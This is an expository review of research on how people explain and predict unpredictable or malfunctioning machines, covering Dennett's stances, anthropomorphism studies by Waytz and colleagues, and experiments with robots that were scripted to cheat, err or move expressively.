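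Several of these people were still looking for a purpose behind the behaviour, as the design stance would lead them to. The person who thought the robot was adjusting to their hands credited it with a function it did not have. The one who thought it was checking its surroundings was nearly right, because the head movements gave the software information about distances. The one who commented on poor sensing assumed a normal design with a fault. Others described the robot as confused or undecided, an example of people turning to mental states when a machine puzzles them. The researchers warned that they could not tell whether participants meant such words literally or had no better ones.

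The comments are better evidence of how people explain a surprise than of how well they can predict the next one. One man felt able to predict the robot's movements after two rounds. When it paused in the third, he found it less predictable but decided it was taking more care and therefore doing the job more safely. This explanation made the pause acceptable to him but gave him no way to predict another.

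Fetch's problems followed a pattern. It had problems on 37 of its 152 journeys from the sofa to the kitchen (24%), but on only 25 of the other 608 (4%). Someone who watched all the sessions could have learned to expect trouble near the sofa, much as the owner of the slow clock learned to subtract five minutes. But each participant saw only four of the journeys from the sofa, probably too few to notice the pattern.

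### Why users cannot usually fall back on physics

Dennett kept the physical stance mainly for breakdowns, but premise 3 holds that even then it usually takes too much effort, and the Robot House study supports this. The robot paused because a calculation was taking too long, not because of a worn motor or a slipping wheel. A visitor could not trace that delay through the circuits, just as Dennett's chess player could not trace the computer's moves that way.

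More detailed knowledge of the design is more likely to explain the behaviour, but it may not be enough either. The researchers had the robot's software and movement records, and they had written the code for both the gradual and the ordinary speed changes. They still could not explain why the robot got stuck 25 times with the more gradual changes and only 8 times with the ordinary ones. They saw no reason why the difference should affect its choice of path. A visitor carrying a cup, who knew far less about the design, was unlikely to work it out.

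Users rely on simple physical predictions all the time. Anyone can predict that a dimming torch will soon go out, or that a robot will not get past a chair in its way. Before the cup experiment began, the researchers warned participants that the robot's momentum would keep it moving if somebody pressed the emergency stop. This prediction from the physical stance takes no calculation and could prevent an injury. Premise 3 is true of predicting which action a complicated machine will take next, but not of predicting roughly where its body can go in the next second.

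Users can also turn the machine off, which the argument leaves out. In the survey by Sarter and Woods, one crew could not get their aircraft out of its automatic approach mode when air traffic control told them to turn away, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off". Switching off the automation gives pilots an aircraft that responds directly to their control inputs, though it does not help them predict the automation. People who have no off switch, or for whom stopping the machine would be dangerous, have a much greater need to predict what it will do.

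### Keeping the design stance and adding a fault

One could object to this argument that people who say a machine is malfunctioning have not abandoned the design stance, because the idea of a malfunction depends on what the machine was designed to do. A stopped clock obeys the laws of physics just as well as a working one, and it counts as broken only because its makers meant it to keep time. On this view, the participant who thought Fetch could no longer sense its surroundings properly was still using the design stance, but assumed the robot had a fault.

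This reply preserves many of the design stance's predictions. If a car's fuel gauge breaks, the driver can still assume that the brakes, lights and steering will work as designed. Knowing the fault can also help people make new predictions. If something jams a robot vacuum cleaner's left wheel while the right one keeps turning, the robot will circle to the left.

Designers also specify what some machines should do after a fault. An airliner coming in to land can follow the glideslope, a radio signal that guides it down to the runway. According to Sarter and Woods, if a 737-300 loses this signal above 1,500 feet, it keeps descending at the same rate, whereas below 1,500 feet both autopilots disconnect. A pilot who knows this can use the design stance to predict what the aircraft will do after the failure. Premise 2 therefore needs to be restricted further, to departures for which the designers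 made no provision, or none that the user knows about.

But deciding that a machine has a fault often removes one prediction without supplying another. An alarm clock can go wrong in many ways, so to predict what it will do, the user has to know which fault it has and what that fault causes. Even the pilots in the simulator found this difficult. When the experimenters cut off the glideslope signal at about 3,000 feet, 54% of the pilots could give the consequences, and only 15% knew what would happen below 1,500 feet. Some took several minutes to notice the failure, although the indicator had vanished from a display they were looking at. In the survey, three pilots reported that after a partial failure they could not tell which parts of the system were still working.

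People can also wrongly assume a fault when a machine is working as designed. A pilot who mistakes an unexpected mode change for a breakdown may report it for repair and see no reason to learn more about the design. The pilot will then be just as surprised the next time the computer does the same thing.

A defender of the design stance could explain any behaviour by supposing a new fault after each surprise, just as a defender of the intentional stance can keep supposing stranger beliefs. The supposed fault is useful only if it helps predict what the machine will do next. If the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner blames a dirty sensor, they can expect it to keep bumping into furniture until they clean the sensor, and fewer bumps afterwards would support the diagnosis. If they say only that the machine is "playing up", they are no better able to predict its behaviour.

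Even a correct diagnosis may not let someone predict what a machine will do next. The argument holds best for intermittent faults that the designers did not plan for. The owner of the alarm clock may find the loose wire and understand exactly why the clock keeps stopping, but until they repair it, they still cannot tell whether it will ring tomorrow.

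## Why unpredictable machines can seem to have minds

When a machine keeps failing and people can't predict from its design what it will do next, many start talking to it. Waytz and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of people scolded their computer when it didn't do what they wanted, and 73% cursed it. Scolding makes sense only if the listener can understand it and behave better next time, so these people were treating the computer, at least for a moment, as if it had a mind. One explanation is that unpredictable machines frustrate a basic human drive, and attributing a mind to them helps satisfy it.

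### The drive to understand, predict and control

The psychologist Robert White described this drive in 1959 and called it *effectance motivation*. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a book chapter on why people see human qualities in other things, explains it as the desire to deal effectively with one's environment by understanding, predicting and controlling it. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had argued in 1950 that uncertainty was the main cause of such a drive in infants. He thought any new object might arouse it, and that it faded as the object became familiar. A robot that stays unpredictable never becomes familiar in this sense, so it should keep arousing the drive for as long as its owner has to deal with it.

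In *On Seeing Human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) made effectance motivation one of three factors in a theory of anthropomorphism. The theory is meant to explain why people credit some things with more human qualities than others, and why they do so more in some situations than in others. Earlier writers had mostly treated anthropomorphism as universal and automatic.

Another of its factors is *elicited agent knowledge*, which is how readily a thing reminds a person of what they know about humans, and how well that knowledge seems to fit. Young children know more about themselves than about other creatures, so they freely attribute human qualities to animals until they learn more about them. Adults are more likely to attribute human qualities to things that look or move like people. The remaining factor is *sociality motivation*, the desire for contact with others. Lonely people are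 more likely to anthropomorphise pets and gadgets, and in experiments, people who were made to feel lonely described their pets as more humanlike.

According to the theory, a humanoid robot that moves erratically around the home of someone who lives alone should seem to have more of a mind than a reliable metal box in a busy office. But this comparison could not show which factor was responsible. To test effectance motivation, an experimenter has to make a machine less predictable without changing its appearance, and compare people who are otherwise alike. Waytz and colleagues found in 2010 that researchers had good evidence for the other two factors but had not directly tested effectance motivation.

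### From surprise to a mind

The theory suggests how a person might get from a surprising machine to a machine with a mind:

1. The machine does something its user did not expect.
2. The user now has a stronger wish to understand the machine and know what it will do next.
3. They look for knowledge that might help, and what they know best is how people behave, starting with themselves.
4. They apply this knowledge to the machine, and so attribute beliefs, desires or feelings to it.

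If a robot vacuum turns away from its dock, its owner might follow these steps and decide that it does not want to stop cleaning yet. If the theory is right, the vacuum should then feel easier to predict, as participants reported in another experiment by Waytz and colleagues.

Research on how people explain one another's behaviour supports the link between wanting to predict someone and looking for causes inside them. People become more likely to explain others' behaviour by lasting traits when experimenters increase their need for understanding or control. Expecting to meet someone has the same effect. Traits are useful for prediction because they change slowly, so a person who was stubborn last week will probably be stubborn tomorrow. But seeing a trait in something is different from seeing a mind in it, since someone can call a computer sluggish without supposing that it wants anything.

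The third step has some support too. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Heider later wrote that the film is chaotic to viewers who see only movement, but orderly once they see the shapes as having motives and feelings. More recently, experimenters gave people mentally demanding tasks while a humanoid robot watched them. Two of these experiments suggested that switching from seeing the robot as an agent with intentions to seeing it as a physical object takes mental effort. If so, knowledge of people comes to mind first, at least with a robot that looks human.

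Waytz and colleagues argue that an unpredictable machine will seem to have a mind only if it can remind someone of a person. If some other kind of knowledge fits the machine better, people will use that to understand it instead. They also describe other responses to a loss of control, such as seeing patterns in random information or relying more on God. People can also satisfy the drive to understand a machine by learning how it works. A pilot who knows the flight computer's modes can explain a sudden change in the rate of descent without attributing a wish to the computer. People with no manual or training should be more inclined to attribute one.

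### Computers that malfunction

Two early studies offer some support for the theory. In the first, participants watched marbles that moved as if they were alive. The experimenters let some participants control the marbles, and those without control described them in more intentional terms. But the experimenters counted only how often participants used such terms, so those without control may have just said more overall. In the second, people rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one, and those with a strong general desire for control rated both dogs as more humanlike. But the dogs may also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness.

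Waytz and colleagues began their studies of machines with computers that people already owned. They asked 49 students to mark on a line how often their computer gave them trouble, and on another how far it appeared to "have a mind of its own". Students who reported more trouble tended to attribute more mind to their computer. The correlation was 0.52 (p < .001), which means that differences in trouble accounted for about 27% of the variation in their answers about mind. Another 63 students rated how far their computer behaved as if it had its own beliefs and desires. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with trouble (p = .007), which accounted for about 12% of the variation.

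The wording of the questions may matter. In everyday English, people say that a shopping trolley has a mind of its own when it won't go straight, without meaning that it thinks. A student who says this about a computer may just be repeating that it causes trouble. The correlation was weaker for the question about beliefs and desires, which avoids the idiom, but the samples were too small to show that the wording was the reason.

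The survey also cannot show that malfunctions caused students to see minds in their computers. Someone who knows little about computers might have more trouble with them and also be more likely to talk about a computer's moods. Waytz and colleagues noted that computer knowledge could explain the link, as could how long the students had owned their computers and how unpleasant the malfunctions were.

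### Gadgets with two possible actions

To test whether unpredictability was the cause, Waytz and colleagues had 32 people rate Clocky and the 29 other robotic gadgets. One was Pillow Mate, a robotic pillow shaped like a human torso that would either hug its owner or curl into a ball when squeezed. As with Clocky, participants read either that the owner could program the response or that it was unpredictable. Each participant read 15 descriptions of each kind. The gadgets described as predictable to half of the participants were described as unpredictable to the rest, so differences between the gadgets could not explain the result.

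Participants then rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The instructions were to take these questions literally. On a scale from 1 to 7, the unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69 (t(31) = 3.47, p = .002). Participants also rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so the higher ratings for mind did not simply reflect a better opinion of those gadgets.

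Waytz and colleagues also tested whether the word "unpredictable" simply brings people to mind because human beings are thought of as unpredictable. They asked another 39 people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, and 24 chose predictable movement. But when asked which kind would remind them more of a human if a technological device moved that way, 17 chose unpredictable movement, 15 chose predictable movement and seven chose neither. They concluded that a simple association between words was an unlikely explanation for their findings. It could still have influenced some participants, since the second question is closer to the task of rating the gadgets.

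The descriptions also differed in who decided whether the pillow would hug its owner. The owner of the programmable Pillow Mate decides this in advance. Nobody decides for the unpredictable version, so the pillow itself might seem to be choosing. A reader could therefore credit it with a little free will without wanting to understand or predict it.

People may also mean ratings like these figuratively. So Waytz and colleagues used a brain scanner to look for signs that volunteers were thinking about the gadgets the way they think about other people. The 23 volunteers studied 32 gadgets until they could say without error which were unpredictable. In the scanner, they rated how much each gadget had a mind of its own, this time from 1 to 5. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.73 and the predictable ones 1.58 (t(22) = 4.20).

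Only the area in and around the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was clearly more active when people judged the unpredictable gadgets. Earlier studies had linked this region, low in the front of the brain, to thinking about other minds. Its activity rose and fell with that of other regions that researchers associate with such thinking. Areas known to respond to lifelike movement or to unpredictable events showed no difference.

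These scans are suggestive, but they don't establish what the volunteers were thinking. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that the same region is active when people process rewards or discover that a prediction was wrong. They relied on the wider pattern of connected regions to rule out such explanations. But that pattern resembles the brain's *default network*, which is active when people rest, so it could also appear if the unpredictable gadgets were easier to judge. Waytz and colleagues considered this unlikely because regions associated with mental effort were no more active for the predictable gadgets.

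The difference in ratings between unpredictable and predictable gadgets was more than three times as large in the scanner experiment as in the earlier one, even though the scale was shorter. The procedure may have exaggerated this difference. The volunteers had just memorised which gadgets were unpredictable, and a coloured background reminded them while they answered. They also answered only the question about "a mind of its own", a phrase people use for things they cannot control.

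### A robot that answered at random

The people who rated gadgets had only read about them. In the museum experiment, 55 visitors dealt with a machine that responded to them, though only through a computer screen. They each put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The program ignored the questions and gave a fixed number of yeses and noes in random order. Visitors then rated how predictable Asimo was and how far it had a mind, including intentions, beliefs, desires and emotions. The averages, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

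| Asimo's ten answers | Predictability rating | Mind rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 3.79 | 1.26 |

The less predictable a version of Asimo seemed, the more mind visitors attributed to it. Waytz and colleagues found that the robot with evenly divided answers received significantly higher mind ratings than the other two versions combined (t(52) = 2.57, p < .015). A sentence in the published article states that visitors rated this robot as more predictable than the others, but the averages show they rated it as less predictable.

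Most of that difference came from the robot that usually said no. Visitors rated the robot with evenly divided answers as having significantly more of a mind than this robot (p = .015), but not significantly more than the robot that usually said yes (p = .33). With only about 18 visitors in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference, but it provides little evidence that a robot with evenly divided answers seems to have more of a mind than one that says yes 80% of the time.

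The visitors' questions may also have affected the ratings. They could ask anything, and some may have asked whether Asimo had feelings or could think. A robot that usually said no would then have denied having a mind, and visitors might have believed it. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the robot that usually said yes should then have received the highest mind ratings, and it did not.

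One result does not fit the theory well. Visitors also rated how well they could understand Asimo's thought process, and their ratings hardly differed among the three robots. Across all visitors, the correlation between understanding and predictability was only 0.04. Effectance motivation is a drive to understand and to predict, so a robot that seems harder to predict should also seem harder to understand. Waytz and colleagues suggest that visitors may have taken the question to be about Asimo's software, or that understanding and predictability are different things in this situation. The question was also odd for visitors who thought Asimo had no thoughts.

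### When people need to predict a robot

None of these results shows that people attributed minds to machines because they wanted to understand them. The experimenters had measured how unpredictable a machine was and how much mind people attributed to it, but not how much people wanted to understand it. In their next experiment, they tried to strengthen that desire without changing the machine.

Sixty-three people watched six short videos of a robot called R1, each of which stopped before R1 finished what it was doing. In one video R1 was putting dishes away, and in another a person hit it. A caption then gave two possible endings, such as R1 striking back or retracting. Some participants only read the captions. The others chose the ending they expected and earned a dollar for each correct choice. Everyone rated R1 before seeing how the videos ended. Those who had made predictions gave it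 an average mind rating of 2.20 out of 7, compared with 1.65 for those who had not (t(61) = 2.18, p < .035).

Both groups watched the same robot, and nobody described it to them as unpredictable. The result therefore cannot come from people associating the word "unpredictable" with human beings. Waytz and colleagues ran the experiment to rule out that explanation. The result also suggests that people can attribute more mind to a machine even if it isn't erratic, provided they have a reason to care what it does next.

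But predicting and being paid always went together. Deciding whether R1 would strike back might lead someone to think about its intentions even without payment. A third group that made predictions without payment would have helped separate the two. The money also had only a modest effect on motivation. Participants who could earn it rated how much they cared about predicting R1 at 4.96 out of 7, compared with 4.22 for the others (p = .055). They also rated R1 as slightly more efficient, and the analysis did not establish that the increase in ratings was specific to R1's mind. Waytz and colleagues did not report how many endings people predicted correctly, so the experiment does not show whether thinking about R1's intentions helped people predict its behavior.

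People also have a reason to predict a robot's behaviour if they expect to interact with it. In 2011, researchers at Bielefeld University in Germany varied whether participants expected to interact with a robot and whether its behaviour was highly predictable. Expecting to interact with the unpredictable robot led people to attribute more human qualities to it. This matches research on how people explain one another's behaviour.

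In the same experiment, people who expected to meet the unpredictable robot were also more willing to accept it, whereas unpredictability had made the gadgets less attractive. Waytz and colleagues had suggested that this depends on what a thing is for. People may dislike a tool that seems to have a mind, but welcome signs of one in a pet or a friend. A robot that someone expects to interact with is probably more like a pet than a battery charger is. However, the participants had not yet met the robot, and living with its unpredictability might have changed their opinion.

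### How much of a mind?

The average mind rating stayed below the middle of the scale in all the experiments by Waytz and colleagues. Four of the 23 volunteers in the scanner gave every gadget the lowest possible rating. Most participants evidently thought these machines had little or no mind, and unpredictability raised their ratings only slightly.

People can rate a machine low on human qualities and still routinely react to it as if it had them. In *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, Bhatti and Robert urge researchers to distinguish mindless from mindful anthropomorphism and to measure both. Roughly, mindless anthropomorphism is an automatic reaction, such as swearing at a printer, and mindful anthropomorphism is a considered judgement that the printer has some human quality. People asked to answer a questionnaire literally will mostly report the mindful kind, so someone who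 curses their computer every day might still give it the lowest rating for consciousness.

Whether people sincerely believe a machine has a mind or only treat it that way out of habit can affect how they behave toward it. According to *Social Cognition Unbound*, an article on the same three factors, seeing an agent as humanlike has implications for whether it is accountable for its actions and deserves moral care. Someone who sincerely believed that a printer had chosen to jam might hold it responsible, while a person who swears at it out of habit probably does not.

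The ratings also do not show that anyone took the intentional stance, because a person can believe a machine has free will, consciousness or emotions without expecting it to act rationally. Higher mind ratings for unpredictable machines are therefore compatible with Dennett's view that people stop assuming rationality after repeated failures. To contradict that view, an experiment would have to show that people keep predicting an erratic machine's behavior by working out what would be rational for it to do.

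The samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the first group of students who rated how much mind their computers had, women's ratings averaged 47 on a 112-millimetre line and men's averaged 21. The difference had a p-value of .003, which would normally count as good evidence, but it did not recur in any of the other studies. The evidence for the effect of unpredictability is stronger because that effect appeared in several experiments with different machines. Three of the people who ran those experiments had also proposed the theory, which makes the result from Bielefeld more valuable.

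Research on robots more generally gives the theory some support. A review of 134 experiments from 2002 to 2023 concluded that the theory explained the findings better than the idea that people anthropomorphise robots just because of how they look. The reviewers also found that the theory didn't explain some influences, such as how autonomous a robot is, and that the experiments' methods varied so much that it was hard to generalise from the results.

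### Unpredictability and lack of control

The gadget experiments varied unpredictability and control together, so they cannot show which of them affected the ratings. An experimenter could separate the two by adding a version of Clocky that always runs away and that nobody can reprogram. If people attributed as much mind to this version as to the unpredictable one, lack of control would be enough to explain the ratings. If they attributed no more mind to it than to the programmable one, unpredictability would be the better explanation.

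The existing evidence supports a role for both lack of control and unpredictability. In the marble study, people who had no control used more intentional language, although the experiment did not make the marbles move less regularly for them. In the museum study, none of the three groups could control Asimo's answers, so a difference in control cannot explain why their ratings differed. That experiment is the best evidence that unpredictability matters by itself, but the result depended mainly on the robot that usually said no.

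In a doctoral thesis in psychology, Dayle David examined whether anthropomorphism is a strategy for compensating for a lack of control, using social robots as the test case (Université Côte d'Azur, 2025). David has also made the experimental data public.

If people see a mind in a robot because they can't control it, designers might reduce the effect by adding a stop button, even if the robot stayed just as hard to predict. If unpredictability is the cause, the button would make little difference, and designers would have to make the robot behave more regularly or give some warning of its next action.

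The evidence also covers only some kinds of unpredictable behaviour. Clocky and Pillow Mate were unpredictable by design, and each had two possible actions that both looked like something a person or an animal might choose to do. It is harder to see a choice in a jammed wheel than in a pillow that may or may not hug someone. Only the survey of students' computers dealt with real malfunctions, and it could not establish what caused the students' answers.

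## Which kinds of unexpected behaviour look intentional

It is easier to believe that a robot vacuum cleaner wants something when it leaves through an open front door than when it circles on one spot, although it has stopped cleaning in both cases. Researchers have compared different kinds of misbehaviour by having a robot cheat at games, play wrong notes or look at the wrong object. Their results suggest that people respond to what an unexpected action achieves as well as to how unexpected it is.

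### Robots that cheat

In 2010, researchers at Yale University had people play rock-paper-scissors against Nico, a humanoid robot that looked like an infant. According to Hart's slides for a university course, *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, the game lasted 20 rounds. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes three versions of the robot: one played fairly, one sometimes announced that it had won when it had lost, and one changed its hand gesture so that it won. Participants spoke more to the robots that cheated, which the Yale researchers took as a sign that they saw more agency in them, meaning the ability to make things happen intentionally. Participants also saw more agency in the robot that changed its gesture than in the one that misreported the result.

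Both kinds of cheating gave the robot a win it had not earned, but a false announcement is easier to blame on a fault, such as a camera misreading the player's hand. It is harder to think of a fault that would make a robot change its rock to scissors just after its opponent has shown paper.

In a later version of the game, from 2015, the robot cheated by changing its gesture in one of four ways: to win, to lose, to turn a win into a tie, or to turn a loss into a tie. Participants were more likely to treat the robot as an agent if it cheated to win than if it cheated in any other way, so the effect did not come from the unexpected change of gesture alone. The experimenters proposed that people have a "cheating detector", which evolved to protect them from exploitation and makes them quick to treat a cheater as an agent.

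Yasuda and colleagues considered two other explanations. People may tend to blame bad outcomes on an outside agent, and a robot that cheats to win makes the player lose. Or people may see a mind behind any breach of a social norm. When someone puts an empty container in a bin, the norm explains the action. If they drop it in the street, an observer has to explain the action by something about the person, such as laziness.

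To test the idea about norms, Yasuda and colleagues had 80 people play 30 rounds against Nao, another humanoid robot, which an experimenter controlled from outside the room. Twice between rounds 11 and 20, after losing, the robot did one of four unusual things, depending on the participant's group: it changed its gesture and claimed the win, swore, insulted the participant's playing, or stopped to stretch its hand. Each group had 20 participants. The experimenters then calculated the share of each participant's words that came in those two rounds, which would be about 7% for someone who talked equally in every round.

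| What the robot did after losing | Average share of words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Changed its gesture to win | 35% |
| Insulted the player | 15% |
| Swore | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

People talked significantly more when the robot cheated than when it stretched its hand (p = .002) or swore (p = .011), though the difference between cheating and insults was less certain (p = .061). Two coders who didn't know which robot each participant had played also read what participants wrote after the game. Participants were more likely to describe the robot as an agent, or as having beliefs, intentions or desires, if it had cheated than if it had stretched its hand.

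Breaking a norm therefore did not always have the same effect, although swearing and insults also produced strong reactions, often amusement. But Yasuda and colleagues went too far in concluding that only cheating makes a robot seem more like an agent after the game. In the written answers, cheating did not differ significantly from swearing or insults. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of swearing or insults.

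Cheating to win serves an obvious goal, but it also deprives the other player of a victory. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, removed this personal loss by having people watch videos of others playing Battleship, in which each player tries to sink the other's hidden ships. They analysed the answers of 179 viewers. A player called Kevin was a man in some videos and a Nao robot in others. Each viewer saw the same Kevin play one game honestly and cheat in another by moving a ship that was about to be hit and calling the shot a miss. The viewers then rated him from 1 to 7.

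| | Intentionality, honest | Intentionality, cheating | Intelligence, honest | Intelligence, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Kevin | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.68 | 4.48 |
| Robot Kevin | 4.91 | 5.29 | 4.95 | 5.22 |

Cheating made Kevin seem more intentional overall (p < .001), so people can see more intention in a cheater without being the victim. The increase was about half as large for the robot as for the man, although this difference was not quite significant (p = .09). Cheating also made the robot seem more intelligent and the man less so. Ullman and colleagues suggest that viewers found it new and surprising for a robot to cheat.

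These ratings came from a single question about intentionality, which Ullman and colleagues thought might have confused viewers. The honest robot scored well above the middle of the scale, perhaps because aiming at a ship also looks intentional. Cheating may also have seemed more intentional because it is wrong. Ullman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people judge immoral acts to be more intentional than neutral ones. Testing a harmless trick that helps the robot win could show whether people are responding to the goal or to the wrongdoing.

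### Choosing between a mind and a mechanism

Researchers studying errors and odd movements have often asked people to choose between mechanical and mental explanations. One tool for this is InStance, a questionnaire about the iCub robot by Marchesi and colleagues. Its original version has 34 scenes, each with three photographs above a slider that runs from a mechanical description (0) to a mental one (100). Participants move the slider from the middle towards the description they find more plausible, and their overall score is their average across the scenes.

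The 106 Italian speakers who first completed the questionnaire averaged 40.73, slightly towards the mechanical end of the scale. Marchesi and colleagues found that this average was significantly above 0 and concluded that people sometimes choose mental explanations. This is weak evidence, because a person who found every mechanical description only somewhat more plausible would also score above 0. The scores for individual scenes are better evidence. They ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so people clearly preferred the mental description in some scenes and the mechanical one in others.

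The answers clustered towards the two ends of the scale, so the average of 41 doesn't mean that most people think of iCub as a machine with a faint trace of a mind. A participant might be sure that iCub is adjusting its grip in one scene and equally sure that it is curious in the next, and still score near 41. One possible reason for the clustering, cited by Marchesi and colleagues, is that people have many words for mindless things and for creatures with minds, but few for anything in between.

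The same robot may also seem more purposeful when it is with people. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the scenes to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best together. These fell into two groups. Scenes in which iCub interacted with a person averaged 50.78, and scenes in which it was alone averaged 30.62. The original Italian answers show a similar gap, with averages of about 50 for the 13 scenes that included people and about 35 for the other 21. The descriptions also changed from scene to scene, so the presence of people may not explain the whole gap.

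The descriptions were difficult to word. Before using the questionnaire, Marchesi and colleagues asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate them without the photographs, from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental). The mental descriptions averaged 8.2, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The team then rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that stage.

A more basic objection is that the slider presents the two descriptions as rivals, when a person may accept both. Veit and Browning (2023), in *Social robots and the intentional stance*, ask why people treat social robots as mere designed artefacts while willingly interacting with them as if they were real agents. They think Dennett's distinction between the two stances can help explain this, and describe social robots as interactive depictions. When a puppet depicts a crocodile, the audience knows that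 a hand is moving a piece of cloth and also that the crocodile wants the sausages. Neither belief has to weaken the other, because one is about the puppet and the other is about the character.

If people think of iCub this way, they have no good place to put the slider. The middle could mean that both descriptions are true, that neither is, or that the person can't decide. A higher score after an experiment might mean that the robot has started to look more intentional, or only that the mechanical description has become less convincing. Two separate sliders, one for each description, could tell these apart. (Datteri's objection, that a mental explanation need not assume rationality, would apply to either version.)

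People may have accepted both explanations even though their answers clustered at the ends. The instructions asked which description was more plausible, so someone who accepted both could still clearly favour one in each scene. Similarly, a theatregoer asked why the crocodile moved might talk about sausages rather than the puppeteer's wrist.

### Wrong notes, loops and lively movements

*Effects of erring behavior in a human-robot joint musical task* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2021) used the InStance questionnaire to compare two kinds of mistake. People performed a musical task with iCub, which made an error in 60% of the repetitions. For half of the participants, it pressed a wrong key, changing one note of the melody. For the other half, it stopped playing the melody and moved endlessly back and forth between two keys. Participants completed the questionnaire before and after the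 task, and the looping error made them less likely to treat iCub as intentional.

The wrong note did not have this effect. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi report in *Exploring the Influence of Human‑Likeness on Attributing Intentionality to Robot Errors* that the humanlike slip kept people attributing mental states to the robot. Both robots made errors in three of every five repetitions, so the number of errors cannot explain the difference. At that rate, neither kind of error would have stayed surprising for long, so the study mainly tests the effect of what an error looks like.

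However, the errors differed in more than their resemblance to human mistakes. The loop stopped the music, while the wrong note left most of it intact. A listener can still tell what the player was trying to play after one wrong note, but a hand moving back and forth between two keys gives no sign of an aim. The loop may also have disrupted the shared task more, which may have lowered participants' opinion of the robot. Testing a robot that fell silent for as long as the loop lasted, then resumed at the right place, would help to separate these explanations.

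People make slips, and they also move less uniformly than machines, so variable movement might be another sign of a mind. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* (Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with iCub seated at a laptop as if playing solitaire, while videos ran on a screen to one side. The robot's head and eye movements either copied a person's irregular movements from a recording or repeated a single pattern. Thirty-four participants with usable data watched both versions and completed half of the InStance scenes after each.

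Participants' average scores were almost identical after the humanlike movements (43.44) and the repetitive ones (43.80; p = .934). A second analysis did find a difference among the 21 people whose scores leaned clearly towards mental or mechanical explanations. They more often chose the kind of explanation that matched the movements they had just watched. But this analysis left out the 13 people with middling scores and recorded only which side of the middle each answer fell on, not how far, so the overall averages are a better guide to how people in general responded.

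Irregular movement alone therefore seems to have had little effect, perhaps because iCub appeared to be doing the same thing either way, playing cards and sometimes glancing at a video. The questionnaire could also have missed a real effect, because its questions were about photographs of iCub in other situations, not the card game. The musical experiment used the same indirect measure, but its looping error was conspicuous enough to change the answers.

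In *Effects of Robot Body Movements on the Adoption of the Intentional Stance*, Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch varied how surprising a robot's actions were and, separately, its style of movement. They put a robotic arm inside a flexible tube, so that it looked like a pillar with no head or face, and filmed it doing three tasks. The unsurprising robot looked at the one yellow brick among three blue ones, knocked over a ball, and followed a moving hand. The surprising robot looked at the blue bricks, knocked over a brick, and ignored the hand. Each robot moved either in straight lines at a steady speed or expressively, along curved paths at changing speeds.

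Each of the 108 participants saw one of the four combinations and used a slider like the one in InStance. Bossema and colleagues classed the 77 people who averaged below 50 as taking the design stance and the other 31 as taking the intentional stance. Ten of those 31 had seen the robot that was both surprising and expressive, more than had seen any other combination.

This is weak evidence. Bossema and colleagues report that the combination produced significantly more intentional readings than the others (p = .05). But if the four groups were the same size and the videos made no difference, a given group would supply ten or more of the 31 about 23% of the time. Their main analysis found no significant effect of surprise, of expressive movement or of the combination, so their conclusion that the results confirmed an effect of surprise is stronger than the data allow.

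The experiment may have been a poor test of surprise anyway. Nobody checked whether participants were surprised when the robot looked at a blue brick. Participants also judged different descriptions, namely whether one robot was "interested in human interaction" and whether another ignored it. A robot that looks at blue bricks also seems to have as much of an aim as one that looks at a yellow brick. Expressive movement made the pillar seem more humanlike (p = .046), but it did not reliably lead people to explain the pillar's actions by what it wanted.

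### Are randomness and apparent purpose different things?

If people saw intentions wherever behaviour became harder to predict, a waterfall would seem more intentional than a cat. Terada and Ito (2010), in *A Reconsideration of “Intentional Stance”*, studied how people sort behaviour of many kinds. They showed 32 people, aged 19 to 25, 60 videos of animals, humans, plants, machines, robots, vehicles, simple objects and natural phenomena. Participants did not have to answer questions about minds. They matched each video to one of three animations of a moving red circle, each of which represented one of Dennett's stances:

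- For the intentional stance, the circle tries to pass under a block, fails, tries again, and then jumps over it.
- For the design stance, the circle pushes squares into a hollow on one side and triangles into a hollow on the other.
- For the physical stance, the circle bounces down a slope, hits the walls a few times and comes to rest.

Terada and Ito then used a statistical method that places two videos close together if the same people gave them the same answers. They interpreted the result as two dimensions. One ran from regular behaviour, which people matched to the sorting circle, to chaotic behaviour, which they matched to the bouncing circle. A wind chime, a waterfall and a person rolling down a hill were close together near the chaotic end. The other dimension separated intentional behaviour from everything else. The videos that looked most intentional lay near the middle, between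 regular and chaotic.

Terada and Ito explain this middle position in terms of goals. An observer who has identified a creature's goal can predict much of what it will do to reach that goal, but not which goal it will take up next. For example, a dog fetching a ball is easy to predict until it notices a squirrel. On this account, a robot could become more and more random without ever seeming to have a goal.

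The evidence for two dimensions is somewhat indirect. Participants had only three animations to choose from, so if they broadly agreed, the videos would form three clusters. Two dimensions are enough to separate any three clusters. The two dimensions accounted for only 28.59% of the variation in the answers, and nobody rated how predictable the behaviour was. The bouncing circle obeys gravity as well as moving irregularly, so people may have matched it to the waterfall because both were falling. The study shows that irregular movement often doesn't look intentional, but the label "chaotic" is Terada and Ito's interpretation.

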